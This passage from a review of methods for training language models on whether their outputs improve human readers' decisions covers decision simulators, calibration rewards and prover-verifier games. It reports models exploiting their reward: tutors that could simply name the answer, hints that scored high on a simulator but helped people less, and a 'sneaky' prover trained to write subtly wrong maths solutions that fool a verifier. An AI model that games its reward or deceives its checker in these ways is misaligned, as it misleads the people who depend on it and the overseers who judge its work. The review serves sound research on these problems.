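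A model can also learn to teach only what the test covers. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an AI chess tutor when a simulated student found a better move after reading its guidance. A tutor could earn that reward by naming the best move, which would leave a real student no better at the next position. The reward also depended on whether the tutor followed the intended teaching style and described the board correctly, which makes this shortcut less effective. Another safeguard is to test readers on problems that the output did not discuss.

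Basing labels on what readers end up believing also takes many readers. If readers are right 60% of the time with one output and 70% with another, a developer would need about 350 readers for each output to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That comparison would cost about $700 at $1 a question, the rate Balepur and colleagues offered users who did not take course credit. Paying a labeller to read both outputs and pick one would cost far less.

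Training tolerates random errors fairly well, however, so a developer can collect a few readers' answers for each of many outputs.

### Training on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) based labels on people's decisions about whether a person or an AI model wrote a short social media post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each. Readers saw a post with a few hints about what to look for, but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, with hints from three leading models. These hints were almost useless, as people were right only 51.3% of the time.

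People made about four decisions with each set of hints, too few to measure each set's effect separately. The researchers therefore trained a *decision simulator* to predict how people would judge a post after reading particular hints. It has the same role as the reward model in RLHF, but it predicts decisions instead of preferences. In 64% of comparisons between two sets of hints for a new post, the simulator correctly identified the set that had helped people more, with ties counted as half. Some of its apparent mistakes must be due to noise in the human results, because so few people saw each set.

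They then trained the model Qwen 3.6 to write hints. The reward was the logarithm of the predicted chance that a reader would decide correctly. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 40% to 80%, and hints that mislead most readers score especially low. The reward did not subtract readers' accuracy before they saw the hint, but this doesn't change which hints score best for a given post, because that baseline is the same for all of them.

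Finally, 1,277 people tested hints from this model and several others. The table shows people's accuracy with four versions of Qwen 3.6 that differed in what their training rewarded.

| Training reward | AI-written posts | Human-written posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human preference (RLHF) | 45.0% | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| The model's own verdict being right | 48.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
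| Predicted decisions of a language model reader | 48.2% | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Predicted decisions of people | 60.7% | 66.6% | 63.7% |

People with no hints were right about 50% of the time. Hints from the model trained on people's decisions raised accuracy by roughly 14 points, and hints from the RLHF model, which was trained on 18,891 real preferences, raised it by about four. People preferred the RLHF model's hints to those of the original models in 62.2% of comparisons, although the hints were not much more useful.

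This may be because people's preferences contained almost no information about which hints were correct. When one set of hints for an AI-written post pointed towards an AI author and the other towards a human, people preferred the correct set only 50.8% of the time.

Reader-accuracy labels have an advantage over preferences in this comparison because only they use gold labels. But the version rewarded for its own correct verdicts also used gold labels. It classified 85.6% of posts correctly, yet readers who saw its hints were only 54.7% accurate. A developer with gold labels therefore can't assume that rewarding correct answers will also produce useful explanations.

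The successful hints may have worked largely by giving away the answer. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe this phrase as informal, which suggests a human author, or as neatly balanced, which suggests an AI. According to a language model judge, hints from the version trained on people's decisions pointed towards an AI author for 81.4% of AI-written posts, compared with under 40% for every other method. Readers would have been even more accurate if they had copied the verdicts of the model that was right 85.6% of the time. The experiment shows that this training can improve readers' decisions, but not that readers learned to recognise AI writing themselves.

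Shu and colleagues assigned people to versions at random, but not all versions were on the website at the same time, and only 97 people used the RLHF hints. The nine-point gap is still much larger than chance would normally produce. In a second task, people guessed the party of a US politician from a short speech. They were right 61.7% of the time with hints from a model trained on people's decisions, and 51.2% with hints from a model that had only received instructions and examples. That test did not include an RLHF version.

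### Rewarding forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that rewards outputs for giving readers the right amount of confidence. A model writes a paragraph about a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 60%, the reward is −0.5, and if it is 1%, the reward is −4.6. A model that can't reliably answer the question therefore gets the highest reward, on average, by expressing uncertainty.

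Band and colleagues trained a language model using a model as the reader, then tested its outputs with people. Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did with a model trained only to be factual, and they were right at least about as often. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the benefit may be smaller for people who would normally question what they read. Confidence also matched accuracy better on science questions and biographies, which suggests that developers may not need gold labels for every subject, but those tests used only automated readers.

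### Prover-verifier games

Readers can also judge an output correctly because it is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions to school maths problems that are easy to check. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each is to be right.

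The prover has a *helpful* role, in which it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a *sneaky* role, in which it gets the highest reward for wrong solutions that do. After each round, the researchers use gold labels to train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so that it learns to reject wrong solutions like those that convinced earlier verifiers. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution.

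The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the two people buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

The researchers tested whether people benefited by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, collecting 15,983 judgements. When training rewarded only correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. The model had started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. With the helpful prover, the contractors' accuracy rose from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover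 solved many more problems.

The game preserved people's ability to check solutions as the model improved, but did not raise it above its starting level. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only on correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%.

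Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Together the models got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single prover trained with the earlier method got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more accurately.

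Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to training on approval. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right, then trained the next verifier on the results. The verifiers became harder to fool, but a pilot with ten participants found no significant improvement in human accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the participants saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

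### Can a model stand in for the reader?

The verifier is a simulated reader. Training became unstable when it had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, while a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. A simulated reader may therefore need to be weaker than the model it judges, but not so weak that training becomes unstable.

Simulated readers are attractive because they can answer thousands of questions an hour. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewarded a small model for writing summaries that let another model answer questions, with no people involved. But outputs that help a model may not help a person.

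In the plans study, the plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent also worked better for people 57% of the time in maths and 63% in trivia. Correcting for noise as before, assuming true success rates 15 points apart, raises these figures to about 67% and 79%, though sampling error could move either by nearly 20 points. The agent may be a better guide than people's own preferences, but it would still often be wrong, and running it more often would not remove mistakes caused by its differences from people.

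The experiment on AI-written posts shows how such a difference can spoil training. Shu and colleagues used a language model as the reader, and it was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same hints were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing and did not need the hints. Its rewards were therefore a poor guide to which hints people need, and training on them helped people about as little as RLHF did.

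A simulator trained on real decisions worked much better, but the model still learned to exploit it. The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints trained to score well on it, but they were actually right 63.7% of the time. For the other three versions in the table, its predictions were accurate or too low. A developer who relied on the simulator alone would have overestimated the improvement over a 50% baseline by more than half.

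Yang and colleagues also trained simulators on records of real people. Their simulated chess players chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it played the student. After guidance, the simulated players found the best move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But the second test compares the simulator's move with a chess engine's preferred move, not with what the real player did after the same advice, so a simulated student that learns too easily would score very well.

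Eight competitive players then rated the resulting tutor's advice. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The better simulator may not explain the whole difference, because only the tutor trained with it also lost reward for misdescribing the board. The players rated the advice without learning from it, so the study measures expert approval and doesn't show whether students would play better.

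*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, lists shortcuts that work only on the simulator among the risks of this kind of training. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that it is hard to know whether a tutor is reliable without thoroughly checking the simulated students behind it. That check requires real people, and the results for AI-written posts suggest repeating it after training, because the model may have learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses.

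### Comparing the options

Reader accuracy is one of several alternatives to ordinary approval. The table compares it with hindsight ratings, expert checking and debate.

| Source of the label | Main cost | Need for gold labels | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader accuracy | Several readers per output, or many decisions to train a simulator | Every test question needs one | People decided better after this training in two tasks |
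| Hindsight rating | Waiting for the outcome or simulating it | None, but the user must be able to observe the outcome | Fewer people regretted their purchases, though simulated customers supplied the training labels |
| Expert checking | Skilled time for every output | None in advance, because the expert's verdict can become one | Mostly indirect |
| Debate | Two sets of arguments and a judge's time | None for the verdict itself | Judges were usually more accurate than with one adviser, but the experiments that trained models through debate used automated judges |

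The methods also differ in whether they would catch the selective reply about the television. An expert who checks each sentence would approve the reply unless told to look for omissions. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to mention the 4K resolution. A buyer who rates the reply in hindsight will have discovered the problem at home, but someone who wrongly decided not to buy because of a reply may not discover the mistake. A reader-accuracy label catches both mistakes if someone has thought to ask readers about the resolution.

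The most direct evidence that training on a label improves people's decisions is for reader accuracy, but it comes from two-option questions with known answers. Reader accuracy is least practical for open-ended requests, where hindsight ratings or debate may be the only options that don't need an answer key. Balepur and colleagues suggest mixing methods, for example, collecting results from real use only for selected cases and asking experts such as teachers to judge others. They also warn that training only on what helps people could be paternalistic, since users may reasonably care how an answer reads as well as what they learn from it.
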